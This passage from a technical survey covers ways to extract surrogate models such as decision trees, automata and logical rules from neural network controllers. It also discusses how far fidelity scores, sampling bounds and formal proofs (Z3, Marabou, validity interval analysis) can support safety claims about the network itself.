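where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected future reward if the controller takes action *a* now and follows the network afterwards, and *V*(*s*) is the expected future reward from following the network throughout. The difference is the cost of taking the worst available action. With an object 60 m away and closing slowly, braking a moment later costs almost nothing, so the weight is close to zero. At 10 m and 8 m/s, the wrong action could cause a collision, so the weight is large.

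VIPER's weighting suits safety work better than TREPAN (described in the previous section), which refines common situations first. The weighting also made the trees much smaller. A perfect score in the Atari game Pong took 769 nodes with the weights and 7,967 without them. However, the weights depend on the original network's estimates of reward, so VIPER will give little weight to any dangerous situation in which the network wrongly estimates about the same reward for every action.

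To prove something about a controller, a verification tool also needs a model of how the world responds to the controller's actions. Bastani and colleagues had no such model for Atari Pong, so they wrote a simplified game in which a ball bounces around a screen and a paddle must stop it at the bottom. The paddle never misses if every ball that starts in the upper half of the screen returns there within a set number of steps, because the same argument applies again after each return. They expressed the tree and the ball's motion as linear formulas and used the Z3 solver to search all permitted starting conditions for an exception.

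The tree had 31 nodes and had played perfectly in tests, but Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could oscillate and miss it. Bastani and colleagues added one condition to the top of the tree, and Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took under five seconds.

Their other proofs were narrower. In the cart-pole task, a controller moves a cart to keep a hinged pole upright. A tree with a single test kept the pole up for all 200 steps of a simulated episode, but the proof covered only the first ten steps and used a linear approximation of the physics. They also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the system would settle at a resting point. Neither the tree nor the network was stable, because the reward only required the pole to stay up. They obtained a provably stable tree by extracting it from a conventional controller instead.

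VIPER's trees test one input at a time, so they can only approximate a sloping boundary with a staircase. The braking network from the first section has such a boundary. It brakes when the time to collision is under four seconds, so its boundary is the line where distance equals four times closing speed. *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) uses a weighted sum of the inputs to choose between several small trees, and this combination can represent a sloping line exactly. On cart-pole, the MoËT model and VIPER's tree both earned the maximum reward, but the MoËT model agreed with the original network on over 99% of steps, compared with 97% for VIPER's tree. Verifying the MoËT models took between 5.5 and 336 seconds, with the same ten-step limit and linear approximation.

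### Why agreement per step misleads

A surrogate that agrees with the network on 99% of steps can still disagree with it at least once in most episodes, because a controller acts many times in each one. If the disagreements are independent, the chance that a 200-step episode contains none is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. For 95% of these episodes to contain no disagreements, the surrogate would have to agree with the network on about 99.97% of steps.

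In practice, the disagreements are unlikely to be independent. They may cluster in a few episodes, which would leave more episodes unaffected. But a single disagreement can take the system into a situation the network would have avoided, where an agreement score measured on the network's own runs no longer applies.

*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes a method for extracting policies as logical rules written in the programming language Prolog. On cart-pole, a list of nine rules agreed with the network about 90% of the time but scored about 210, compared with the network's 490. In a simulated moon landing, rule lists fitted only to the network's own runs crashed almost every time. More detailed lists agreed with the network more often but also crashed.

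A low agreement score can be just as misleading. In a game where an agent must fetch a key and open a door, Garrido-Merchán's programs agreed with the network in about 91% of situations, and some of the decision trees agreed in about 99%. Both performed about as well as the network, including on grids larger and smaller than the one used for extraction.

Bastani and colleagues prove that ranking two policies by their agreement with the best policy can put them in the wrong order. In their example, an agent walks along a corridor with the largest reward down a side turning just before the left end and a slightly smaller one at the right end. Always walking left agrees with the best policy everywhere except at the turning but earns nothing, while always walking right disagrees with it almost everywhere but earns nearly the maximum.

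A mathematical bound based on agreement alone is correspondingly weak. Garrido-Merchán shows that replacing a network with a surrogate can reduce the total reward by at most

2*R*ε / (1 − γ)²,

where *R* is the largest reward or penalty in a single step, ε is the share of steps on which the two disagree, and γ is a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. In a small key-and-door game with γ = 0.99 and 5% disagreement, the bound was about 990, although the surrogate's total reward actually differed from the network's by only 0.07. A second bound, which multiplies each disagreement by its effect on future reward, gave exactly 0.07. Calculating it required a complete model of the game and a list of all 16,944 situations that could arise.

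### Using the surrogate instead of the network

Engineers can deploy the surrogate instead of the network, so that any proof about the surrogate applies to the controller they use. The surrogate then does not have to resemble the network, which becomes a source of training examples. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes a broader case for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones.

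Garrido-Merchán's method extracts a Prolog program from a network, then tries changes to the program's rules and keeps a change only if an exact calculation shows that it increases the total reward. For networks whose training had stopped early, the edited programs reached the best possible score in 14 of 15 runs and beat the original network in all 15, but they agreed with the network on only about 71% of steps. The paper describes the result as "a repaired program rather than a faithful clone". Such a program may be the better controller, but its good behaviour is not evidence that the network behaves well.

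A surrogate often performs somewhat worse than the network it replaces. In the moon landing task, Garrido-Merchán's best rule lists scored 155, compared with 221 for the network. For a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree came closer, with 4,014 against 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes, far too many for a person to read. The problem gets worse with more inputs. Garrido-Merchán proves that when rules test one input at a time, the number of regions needed to follow a sloping boundary at a given precision can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

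The proof does not cover the whole system either. VIPER's Pong tree takes the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as its inputs, so another component has to extract them from the image. That component, like the filters in NeSyFOLD, needs its own evidence. The proof also depends on the model of the world. For the simplified Pong game, it assumes that the ball never moves too slowly in the vertical direction.

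### Replaying counterexamples on the network

Engineers who keep the network can still use a surrogate's failures. Khmelnitsky and colleagues do this with a method they call property-directed verification. The engineer writes the required property as an automaton that accepts every sequence the network is allowed to accept. As L* learns a surrogate, a program checks each proposed automaton against the property without waiting for an accurate one.

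If the check finds a forbidden sequence that the surrogate accepts, the program runs the network on it. If the network accepts it too, the network violates the property and the search ends. If the network rejects it, the surrogate was wrong, and L* uses the sequence to improve it. When a surrogate passes the check, the program uses random samples to look for sequences that the network accepts and the surrogate rejects. It passes any it finds back to L*. If it finds none, it reports that the property holds.

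Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared this method with two alternatives on 138 properties of 30 small networks. One tested the network directly on random sequences. The other extracted a complete automaton and then checked it.

| Method | Violations found | Average time | Average runs of the network | Average length of counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 s | 286,063 | 111 |
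| Extract, then check | 30 | 444 s | 3,701,916 | 7 |
| Property-directed | 109 | 21 s | 28,318 | 11 |

Random testing found the most violations, so the surrogate was not essential for detecting them, but it made the search more efficient and the counterexamples shorter. It could also reveal a pattern behind an error. If a counterexample passes through a loop in the automaton, engineers can repeat the loop and see whether the network keeps failing. For 81 of the 109 violations, this produced a family of failing sequences.

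A surrogate can help find errors without being accurate. In another experiment, Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained seven networks to recognise chains of contact between people, to help trace infections. The networks averaged 99% accuracy on test data, but property-directed verification found an error in each, in about 0.4 seconds on average, using automata with two states.

The method requires someone to express the property as an automaton, and the search may never finish. A report that the property holds is also much weaker evidence than a counterexample. It means that, with high probability, the network violates the property on less than a fraction ε of sequences from the sampling distribution. Random testing of the network gives the same kind of guarantee without a surrogate.

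Engineers can also replay a controller's counterexamples on the network by starting it from the same situation. In the simplified Pong game, the network did not have the fault that Z3 found in the tree. Bastani and colleagues note that they could not tell whether the network had other faults.

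## What fidelity scores measure and how much they support

Replaying a surrogate's failures on the network shows only how the network behaves on those inputs. To draw conclusions from the surrogate about untested inputs, engineers need evidence that the two models agree more widely, usually a fidelity score. A score of 99% can support a strong claim about the network or no claim at all, depending on where the test inputs came from, how many there were and how many of them were hazardous.

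### Formulas for agreement

Let *f* be the network, *g* the surrogate and *x* a random input from some distribution, such as the operating distribution. When the outputs are categories like "brake" and "do not brake", the basic score is the agreement rate:

fidelity = Pr(*g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)).

In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2025), Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues distinguish this probability from the share of inputs in a particular list on which the two models agree. Published fidelity scores are nearly always shares of this kind, and they estimate the probability of agreement only for the distribution from which the listed inputs were drawn.

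Engineers can also calculate agreement within a region *H*, such as the hazard region:

fidelity in *H* = Pr(*g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) | *x* is in *H*).

The overall agreement rate is an average of the rates inside and outside *H*, weighted by the share of inputs in each. If *H* contains 0.5% of inputs, a drop from perfect agreement in *H* to none lowers the overall rate by only half a percentage point.

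A single rule, "if the input satisfies A, the output satisfies B", needs two numbers:

precision = Pr(*f*(*x*) satisfies B | *x* satisfies A),

coverage = Pr(*x* satisfies A).

Suppose 50 inputs in a log of 10,000 satisfy the braking rule's condition (an object under 20 m away and closing at more than 5 m/s), and the network brakes for 49 of them. The rule's precision is 98% and its coverage is 0.5%. Engineers can often raise precision by narrowing the condition, say to under 5 m and more than 15 m/s, but the rule then leaves out most of the situations they care about. A precision figure therefore means little without the coverage. For a safety argument, the most useful measure of coverage is the share of the hazard region that satisfies the condition of at least one rule.

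Some networks output a number. A braking network might output a deceleration in m/s², for example. The usual score is then explained variance:

*R*² = 1 − E[(*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))²] / Var(*f*(*x*)),

where E is the average over inputs. A score of 1 means that the outputs are always equal, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than a constant equal to the network's average output. At 0.92, the typical difference between the two models is √0.08, or about 28% of the standard deviation of the network's outputs.

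Explained variance can also hide rare errors. Suppose the standard deviation of the network's output is 1 m/s² and the surrogate is exact except on one input in a thousand, where it predicts a deceleration of 5 m/s² and the network doesn't brake. The average squared difference is 0.001 × 25 = 0.025, so the score is 0.975.

### From agreement to a limit on violations

Let P be a requirement that applies to one output at a time, such as "brake if the object is under 20 m away and closing at more than 5 m/s". Take any input on which the network violates P. If the surrogate gives the same output, then it violates P as well. If it gives a different output, then the two models disagree. Every violation by the network is therefore also a violation by the surrogate or a disagreement, which gives

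Pr(*f* violates P) ≤ Pr(*g* violates P) + Pr(*f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*)).

This holds for any input distribution, as long as all three probabilities refer to the same one. A requirement that involves several outputs, such as one about a whole driving episode, needs a disagreement term for each output.

If a program has proved that the surrogate never violates P, the first term on the right is zero and the bound equals the disagreement rate. Suppose the braking surrogate always brakes in the hazard region, which contains 0.5% of inputs, and agrees with the network on 99.2% of all inputs. The inequality limits the network's violations to 0.8% of inputs. But P applies only in the hazard region, so the network could not violate it on more than 0.5% of inputs anyway. Out of 100,000 inputs, 500 would be hazardous and the models would disagree on 800. Those 800 could include every hazardous input, in which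 case the network would fail to brake on all 500.

Dividing the overall disagreement rate by the region's share of inputs gives an upper bound on the disagreement rate within the region. Here that is 0.8% / 0.5%, or 160%, so the surrogate could disagree with the network on every input in the region. To guarantee at most 1% disagreement in the hazard region, overall agreement would have to be at least 99.995%. The best TREPAN tree described earlier agreed with its network on 96.8% of test examples.

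Engineers can avoid this problem by measuring all three probabilities within the hazard region. However, the surrogate always brakes there, so it disagrees with the network exactly when the network fails to brake. Measuring their agreement is therefore the same as testing the network directly, and the surrogate adds no evidence for this requirement.

A surrogate is more useful when there are many requirements. The models disagree on the same inputs whichever requirement is being checked, so one limit on disagreement applies to every requirement, including any that engineers write later. If the models disagree on at most 0.1% of hazardous inputs and a program proves that the surrogate meets 50 requirements, the network violates each of them on at most 0.1% of hazardous inputs. Engineers could instead check the network's recorded outputs against each requirement, but each of those 50 statistical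 conclusions would have its own chance of being wrong.

The numerical outputs of a network and its surrogate are seldom exactly equal, so the surrogate has to meet the requirement with a margin. Suppose the network must decelerate at 6 m/s² or more in the hazard region, and the surrogate always decelerates at 7 m/s² or more there. The network can fall short only where the two differ by more than 1 m/s². By Markov's inequality, the probability of a difference larger than *t* is at most the average squared difference divided by *t*². If the network's output has a standard deviation of 1 m/s² and the explained variance is 0.92, the bound is 0.08 / 1² = 8% of inputs. This is 16 times the size of the hazard region, so even this high score does not rule out the network falling short throughout the region.

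### How many tests are enough

The calculations so far treat the disagreement rate as known, but engineers have to estimate it. Suppose they improve the surrogate until it matches the network on all of *n* new random inputs. If the true disagreement rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no disagreement is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

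because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, the disagreement rate is therefore no more than about 3/*n*. A single disagreement in the sample raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

If 30,000 random inputs produce no disagreements, the upper limit on the disagreement rate is 0.01%. But only about 150 of those inputs fall in the hazard region, so the limit there is 3/150, or 2%. The network could still fail to brake for one hazardous object in 50.

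| Source of test inputs | Number of tests | Tests in hazard region | Limit on disagreement, all inputs | Limit on disagreement, hazard region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating distribution | 30,000 | about 150 | 0.01% | 2% |
| Operating distribution | 6,000,000 | about 30,000 | 0.00005% | 0.01% |
| Hazard region only | 30,000 | 30,000 | no useful limit | 0.01% |

Sampling directly from the hazard region gives the same limit there as random sampling with 200 times as many tests, but engineers must define the region in advance and generate realistic inputs from it. This is fairly easy when the inputs are distance and closing speed, and much harder when they are camera images.

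The limit also applies only to the distribution of test inputs that engineers use within the region. If objects closer than 3 m make up 1% of the hazardous test inputs, then only 300 tests cover them and the limit for those objects is 1%. Engineers can divide the region into bands and test each one separately, although no number of samples can establish that the models agree on every input. TREPAN raises a similar problem because it generates new inputs for each branch of its tree. Ozaki and colleagues point out that this kind of sampling changes the distribution, so their guarantee would need adapting to cover TREPAN's trees.

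The 3/*n* limit assumes that the tests are independent, and consecutive frames of a driving log are not. At 30 frames per second, 30,000 frames cover less than 17 minutes and perhaps a handful of close encounters. The number of separate encounters is a better estimate of *n* than the number of frames.

The limit also assumes that engineers settled on the surrogate before seeing the test inputs. If an algorithm picked it from many candidates because it matched those same inputs, a bad candidate may have matched them by luck. When there are *N* candidates and the chosen one matches every input, the required number of inputs is

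*n* = (ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where ε and δ are, as before, the tolerable disagreement rate and the tolerable chance of exceeding it. With one candidate and δ = 0.05, this reduces to 3/ε.

Ozaki and colleagues applied this reasoning to language models that had to fill in "he" or "she" in sentences about a person's birth period, location and occupation. They set ε at 0.2 and δ at 0.1. By their count of the possible trees with 18 tests, a tree that matched every example would need 329 of them. Checking a finished tree on new sentences would take only 12. (The template allowed just 360 different sentences, so running the language model on all of them would have cost little more than 329 examples and left no uncertainty.)

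### Agreement with the network or with the truth

The requirement P can also be "the output is correct". The inequality then implies that the network's error rate is at most the surrogate's error rate plus the disagreement rate. The same holds with the two models swapped, so their accuracies differ by at most the disagreement rate. If a network is 95% accurate and a surrogate agrees with it on 98% of inputs, the surrogate's accuracy is between 93% and 97%.

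Many researchers have wanted extracted rules to score highly on both fidelity and accuracy. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, pointed out that this is sometimes impossible and called the problem the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. When the network gives a wrong output, rules cannot both match that output (fidelity) and give the correct one (accuracy). One of Zhou's earlier algorithms gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy under one setting and the reverse under another. The usual evaluation framework provided no basis for choosing between them.

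Zhou traced the problem to a confusion between two goals. The first is to obtain an accurate, readable model, using the network as a tool to produce it, so fidelity is irrelevant. The second is to understand the network itself. Accuracy is then irrelevant, and rules more accurate than the network are undesirable because they do not show how it works. Engineers who keep the network and present the rules as evidence about it have the second goal, so they should choose the high-fidelity setting.

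Engineers still need to know the correct outputs, because the dilemma arises only where the network is wrong. Suppose a network is wrong on 1% of inputs and a surrogate disagrees with it on 0.8%. If all the disagreements are corrections, the surrogate reproduces only a fifth of the network's errors. The M-of-N rules described earlier reproduced 10% and 31% of their networks' errors on the training examples. To detect how many errors a surrogate misses, engineers have to calculate agreement separately for the inputs that the network gets wrong.

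A surrogate with high fidelity can also predict real outcomes much less accurately than the network does. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs. The surrogate explained 92% of the variance in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variance in actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a linear model that Eshbaugh fitted directly to the costs. Someone who wanted to learn what drives insurance costs would therefore have done better to use the directly fitted model than the surrogate.

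This gap is surprisingly large. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits to the same data, the surrogate's additional error (11% of the variance) would have to be part of the network's own 13% error. A linear correction could then have raised the network's score from 87% to about 98%, which is hard to believe. The fitting procedure or a small test set may explain some of the gap.

In another experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices using only data from the middle 80% of the income range, and again fitted a linear surrogate. The table compares the models inside that range and in the two excluded groups. Error is the root-mean-square difference from the actual prices.

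| Income group | Surrogate's fidelity | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity was nearly the same in the middle and highest groups, but the surrogate was much less accurate than the network in one and more accurate in the other. In the lowest group, fidelity dropped sharply, although the network was almost as accurate as in the middle group. Part of this drop may come from the formula, because if the network's predictions vary less within the lowest group, Var(*f*(*x*)) is smaller and the same absolute differences produce a lower score. Either way, the drop could not be predicted from a score in the middle of the range.

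### Flagging doubtful inputs

An average score does not show whether the surrogate matches the network on a particular input. A decision tree offers a rough estimate, because each leaf contains a known mixture of the network's outputs. If the network braked for 97% of the training inputs that reached a leaf, 97% is the natural estimate of the tree's fidelity there. *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors* (Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl, 2022) tested such estimates on 25 data sets and found them too high by six percentage points on average, and by 19 in the worst case. We should expect overestimates because the tree-building algorithm chose the leaves to fit the same training inputs.

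They set aside a third of the training data and used it to correct the estimates with a technique called Venn-Abers prediction. For each new input, the technique recalculates the probability of "brake" twice, once as though the network had braked for that input and once as though it had not. The two results are the ends of an interval, which is narrower when the set-aside data contains more similar inputs, because one additional case then makes less difference. After this correction, the average estimate was within one percentage point of the true fidelity.

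Johansson and colleagues illustrated the method with a network that predicts whether a molecule will inhibit an enzyme that helps the body break down drugs. One rule in the extracted tree predicted that the network would output "no inhibition" for molecules with a low value on a measure of solubility, with an interval of 96% to 100%. The researchers labelled another leaf "indecisive" because its interval was 45% to 66%. Chemists could compare the first rule with what they know about the enzyme, and they would know not to rely on the tree for molecules in the indecisive leaf.

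Venn-Abers prediction is related to conformal prediction, which *Rule extraction with guarantees from regression models*, an earlier paper by Johansson and other colleagues, applies to numerical outputs. In its simplest form, conformal prediction works like this:

1. Run the network and the surrogate on 999 inputs that played no part in building the surrogate.
2. Record the size of the difference between their outputs for each input, and sort these differences from smallest to largest.
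3. Take the 950th, say 0.4 m/s².
4. For a new input, predict that the network's output is within 0.4 m/s² of the surrogate's.

If the new input comes from the same distribution as the other 999, its difference is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. The prediction therefore has at least a 950/1,000, or 95%, probability of being right however poor the surrogate is, but a poorer surrogate gets wider intervals. Refined versions let the width vary between inputs, so that a wide interval marks inputs on which the surrogate is a poor guide. When the outputs are categories, the method can output a set of possible answers, and a set containing both "brake" and "do not brake" indicates that the surrogate is a poor guide for that input.

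Each interval in Johansson and colleagues' trees describes the average over a group of inputs that the tree treats alike, so it can hide a small cluster of failures, just as TREPAN's criterion for ending a branch can. Their claim that a user would always know exactly how well the tree approximates the network for every input is therefore too strong. Similarly, a 95% guarantee over all driving permits errors on 5% of inputs, which is ten times the size of the hazard region. Engineers can calibrate on hazardous inputs alone, but they then need enough of them, as they do for any other test.

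### Scores that compare reasons

Two models can give the same output because of different features of the input. *Beyond Prediction Similarity* (Mariotti, Sivaprasad and Alonso Moral, 2023) proposed a score called ShapGAP to detect this. It uses SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among the features of the input. SHAP adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages these changes over all possible orders. The result is a list *S*(*x*) with one value per feature.

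ShapGAP compares the network's list with the surrogate's and averages the result over *n* inputs. It has two versions:

Euclidean ShapGAP = (1/*n*) Σ ‖*S*_f(*x*ᵢ) − *S*_g(*x*ᵢ)‖,

cosine ShapGAP = (1/*n*) Σ (1 − cos θᵢ),

where θᵢ is the angle between the two lists for input *x*ᵢ. The cosine version ignores the overall size of the values and ranges from 0, for lists in the same proportions, to 2, for opposite ones.

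Suppose an object is 18 m away and closing at 6 m/s. The network brakes, and SHAP assigns 0.5 to distance and 0.3 to closing speed. A surrogate that uses only distance also brakes, but its SHAP values are 0.8 and 0. The outputs agree, so ordinary fidelity is perfect for this input, but the Euclidean distance between the two sets of SHAP values is 0.42 and the cosine distance is 0.14.

It is less clear how often such differences occur in practice. Mariotti and colleagues tested the score on health and finance data and warn that an accurate surrogate can have unfaithful explanations. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) reports a more reassuring result for surrogates of computer simulations. Those that made similar predictions also tended to have similar SHAP values, and the two kinds of similarity had a correlation of about 85%.

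Results for anomaly detectors, which pick out unusual records, are mixed. *Differential Privacy for Anomaly Detection* (2024) uses ShapGAP to compare detectors before and after adding noise to their training data to protect people's privacy. For one type of detector, agreement between outputs fell as ShapGAP rose, so the two scores provided much the same information. For another type, Euclidean ShapGAP rose, but outputs still agreed on 90% to 100% of records at all but the highest noise level. Cosine ShapGAP hardly changed, because the noise had altered the size of the SHAP values but not the relative importance of the features. This is a much milder difference than a change in which features mattered most.

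A more basic limitation of ShapGAP as evidence of faithfulness is that it can show that two models respond to different features, but a low score does not show that they work in the same way. SHAP values depend only on a model's outputs for different combinations of features, so two models with identical outputs everywhere have identical SHAP values, even if they compute those outputs in different ways. SHAP values can also misrepresent which features matter. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) cites examples of classifiers for which exact SHAP values rank features with no influence on a prediction above the most influential ones.

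An online catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, a German research centre for AI, lists other ways to compare two models' reasons. One counts how many of the most important features the models share. Another compares counterfactuals, which are changes to an input that would alter the output. For the object at 18 m and 6 m/s, a network that brakes when the time to collision is under four seconds would stop braking if the distance rose to 24 m. The original braking surrogate would stop braking if it rose to 20 m. An engineer can interpret this 4 m difference more easily than a ShapGAP of 0.42, and can see from it where the two models would act differently.

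Chlenski and colleagues also score answers and reasons separately in their comparison of eleven language models, described in the first section. Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation between two models' preferences for "true" over "false", and attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between the effects of deleting a sentence on each model. The median was 0.718 for prediction fidelity and 0.451 for attribution fidelity. Unlike explained variance, a squared correlation is unaffected by differences in scale, so two models would still have a prediction fidelity of 1 if one's preferences were always twice as strong as the other's.

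Noise alone does not explain the lower figure. Shuffling the effects of the deletions gave a score of 0.175, and repeated runs of the same model gave at least 0.913. The size of the gap depends on what is deleted. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered attribution fidelity to 0.168 but left prediction fidelity at 0.719.

The gap also depends on whether the questions are pooled. Pooling raises prediction fidelity because the models tend to be right about the same questions. It doesn't raise attribution fidelity, because each deletion changes a preference within a single question. The table gives the medians with and without pooling.

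| Questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Keeping only the questions that both models get right narrows the range of preferences, which tends to lower a correlation. The reversal in the last two rows therefore does not show that the models agree more about reasons than about answers.

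These surrogates were language models that had not been trained to imitate the models they stood in for, so the figures don't estimate how well a purpose-built rule set or decision tree would do. Chlenski and colleagues use the figures to recommend directly testing any claim about which inputs drive a model's output, because agreement between outputs can overstate the support for such a claim. That recommendation applies more widely than to surrogates of this kind.

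Their most detailed example also shows that attribution fidelity, like agreement between outputs, varies from input to input. The open model Qwen 2.5-14B predicted which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o's answer. In a third of cases, a single sentence gave the strongest support to Qwen's own answer. Qwen identified the right sentence in 82% of those cases, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for a simple method that counted shared words. In the remaining cases it was right 47% of the time. The results were no better when only the cases in which Qwen was most confident of its answer were selected.

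## Proving that a rule holds for the network itself

A surrogate with a very high fidelity score can still disagree with the network on untested inputs, and so can an automaton extracted with sampling guarantees. Engineers can avoid this problem by trying to prove that the network itself obeys an extracted rule. If the proof succeeds, the network obeys the rule on every input that the rule covers, including inputs unlike any in the training data. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone found the rule or how closely the surrogate matched the network, so the engineers can discard the surrogate.

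### Validity interval analysis

*Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (Thrun, 1994) introduced validity interval analysis, a method for proving that a rule holds for the network itself. To prove "if A, then B", the method assumes that some input satisfies A and violates B. It then calculates the range of values that each unit could take and keeps narrowing these ranges. If a range becomes empty, no such input exists and the rule is true.

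Suppose a tiny braking network has two inputs, distance *d* and closing speed *v*, and two hidden units:

*h*₁ = ReLU(4*v* − *d*),

*h*₂ = ReLU(3 − *d*),

output = *h*₁ − 5*h*₂.

ReLU is a common function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Thrun's networks used a smooth S-shaped function, but the method works the same way. The network brakes if its output is above zero. The first hidden unit is on when the time to collision is under four seconds. The second hidden unit has a quirk: it discourages braking for objects closer than 3 m.

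The conjecture is the braking rule: if *d* is under 20 and *v* is above 5, the network brakes. Working forwards from the inputs, *h*₁ must be above 0 and *h*₂ must be between 0 and 3, so the output is above −15. This does not settle the matter, because it combines the lowest value of *h*₁, which occurs near 20 m, with the highest value of *h*₂, which occurs at 0 m. Working backwards from the output gives more information:

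1. Assume that the network does not brake. Then *h*₁ is at most 5*h*₂.
2. Since *h*₂ is at most 3, *h*₁ is at most 15.
3. Since *h*₁ is above 0, *h*₂ must be too, so *d* is under 3.
4. If *h*₁ is at most 15, then 4*v* is at most 15 + *d*, which is under 18. So *v* is under 4.5.
5. The rule applies only when *v* is above 5, so no input meets all these conditions. The rule is proved.

If the 5 in the output formula is changed to 10, the same steps give *d* under 3 and *v* under 8.25, which is compatible with the rule's condition. The rule is then unproved, but not necessarily false. The calculation does show where to look for a counterexample. At 0.5 m and 6 m/s, the output is 23.5 − 25 = −1.5, so the network fails to brake and the rule is false.

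Thrun calculates the ranges with linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest and smallest values of a weighted sum under linear constraints. The method never confirms a false rule, but it can fail to confirm a true one because it handles each layer of weights separately.

The conjectured rules can come from any source. Thrun usually started from a single input and widened the rule around it as long as the proof still worked, but also suggested testing rules from a decision-tree algorithm. The branches of a TREPAN tree could also serve as conjectures.

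Thrun tested the method on a network that modelled the position of a robot arm with five joints. Some joint angles would drive the arm into the table it stood on, and the rules described which angles were safe. One rule needed limits on only two joints and covered 17.1% of all configurations. Covering the rest was much harder:

| Proved rules | Share of configurations covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
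| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

The rules became more specific near the boundary between safe and unsafe configurations, where the tip of the arm was close to the table. Because that boundary is curved, no finite number of these rules can cover every configuration, and the gaps tend to be near the boundary, where a wrong answer is most likely to matter. The proofs also apply to the network's model of the arm, so if that model is slightly wrong, a proved rule can classify a position as safe when the real arm would hit the table.

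### Rules about units inside the network

Conditions on distance and speed are easy to read, but conditions on individual pixels are not. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe a tool that finds conditions on a network's internal units instead. It works in four steps:

1. Run the network on a set of examples and record the units in one layer, either as on or off or as exact values.
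2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the network's output from these records.
3. Turn each path through the tree that leads to only one outcome into a rule, such as "if unit 2 is on and unit 7 is off, the output is 'brake'".
4. Pass the rule with the most supporting examples to Marabou, a program that searches for an input that violates a stated property or proves that there is none.

Marabou checks a narrower claim than the rule itself. Prophecy finds the smallest and largest values of each input and each unit in the layer among the supporting examples, and restricts the proof to inputs within these limits. If the supporting examples for a braking rule include no objects closer than 3 m, the proof does not cover such objects.

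If the proof fails or runs out of time, Prophecy narrows the region and tries again. It first fixes the layer's values to those of a single example and then fixes the input as well. The last attempt always succeeds, because it only confirms the network's output for an example that the tool has already run. A reported success therefore means little without a description of the region it covers.

Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Marabou took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5 that had 4,332 supporting images. The rule uses a ten-unit layer that appears to be the network's output layer, with one unit per digit. If so, the rule requires little more than a high score for 5 and low scores for the other digits, which would explain why the proof was quick.

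A rule for the digit 2 used an earlier layer of 32 units and had 917 supporting images. In 20 minutes, Marabou proved that the network would not confuse these inputs with six of the other nine digits, but it timed out on the remaining three. The rule made no errors on the training images and was right for 94.7% of the test images it covered.

A rule about internal units is hard to compare with a safety requirement, which is usually about inputs. Engineers can connect the two by proving first that every input in the hazard region produces a certain pattern of internal units, and then that this pattern always leads to braking. Each proof involves only part of the network, and engineers can reuse the second for other requirements that call for braking.

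Researchers can find rules in much larger models than they can prove them for. Gopinath and colleagues extracted rules from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, in 81 seconds, using 263,168 recorded values per image. A rule for predicting when CLIP would classify an image correctly was right 67% of the time on test images. Gopinath and colleagues report no proof of this rule.

### How hard the check is

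*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) proves that deciding whether a rule holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. Roughly, this means a counterexample is quick to check once found, but every known method of ruling out counterexamples can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The result covers rules with limits on single inputs, rules with weighted sums of inputs, M-of-N rules, and rules of the form "if this input increases, the output does not fall".

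Wurm's proof turns a logical formula of a standard type into a network whose output can reach 1 if and only if some combination of true and false values satisfies the formula. The rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" then holds exactly when the formula has no solution. A fast way to check every such rule would therefore also be a fast way to solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists think have no fast general solution.

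This result concerns the worst case, and many individual rules are easy to check, as the digit 5 example shows. In practice, engineers set a time limit and get a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. A timeout doesn't show whether the rule is true, so it cannot count as a pass in a safety case. After a timeout, engineers can try a narrower rule, a smaller network or a network trained to be easier to verify.

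Wurm also remarks that, to the author's knowledge, nobody had previously tried to verify extracted rules. Thrun's paper contradicts this, since it describes how to verify a rule by refuting its negation and reports thousands of rules checked that way. An earlier version of Prophecy also proved rules in 2019. The difficulty of the task was partly known too, because an extracted rule has the same form as the properties that network verifiers check, and researchers had shown in 2017 that checking those properties is equally hard. Wurm's contribution is to extend the analysis to several types of rule and to ask two further questions about sets of rules.

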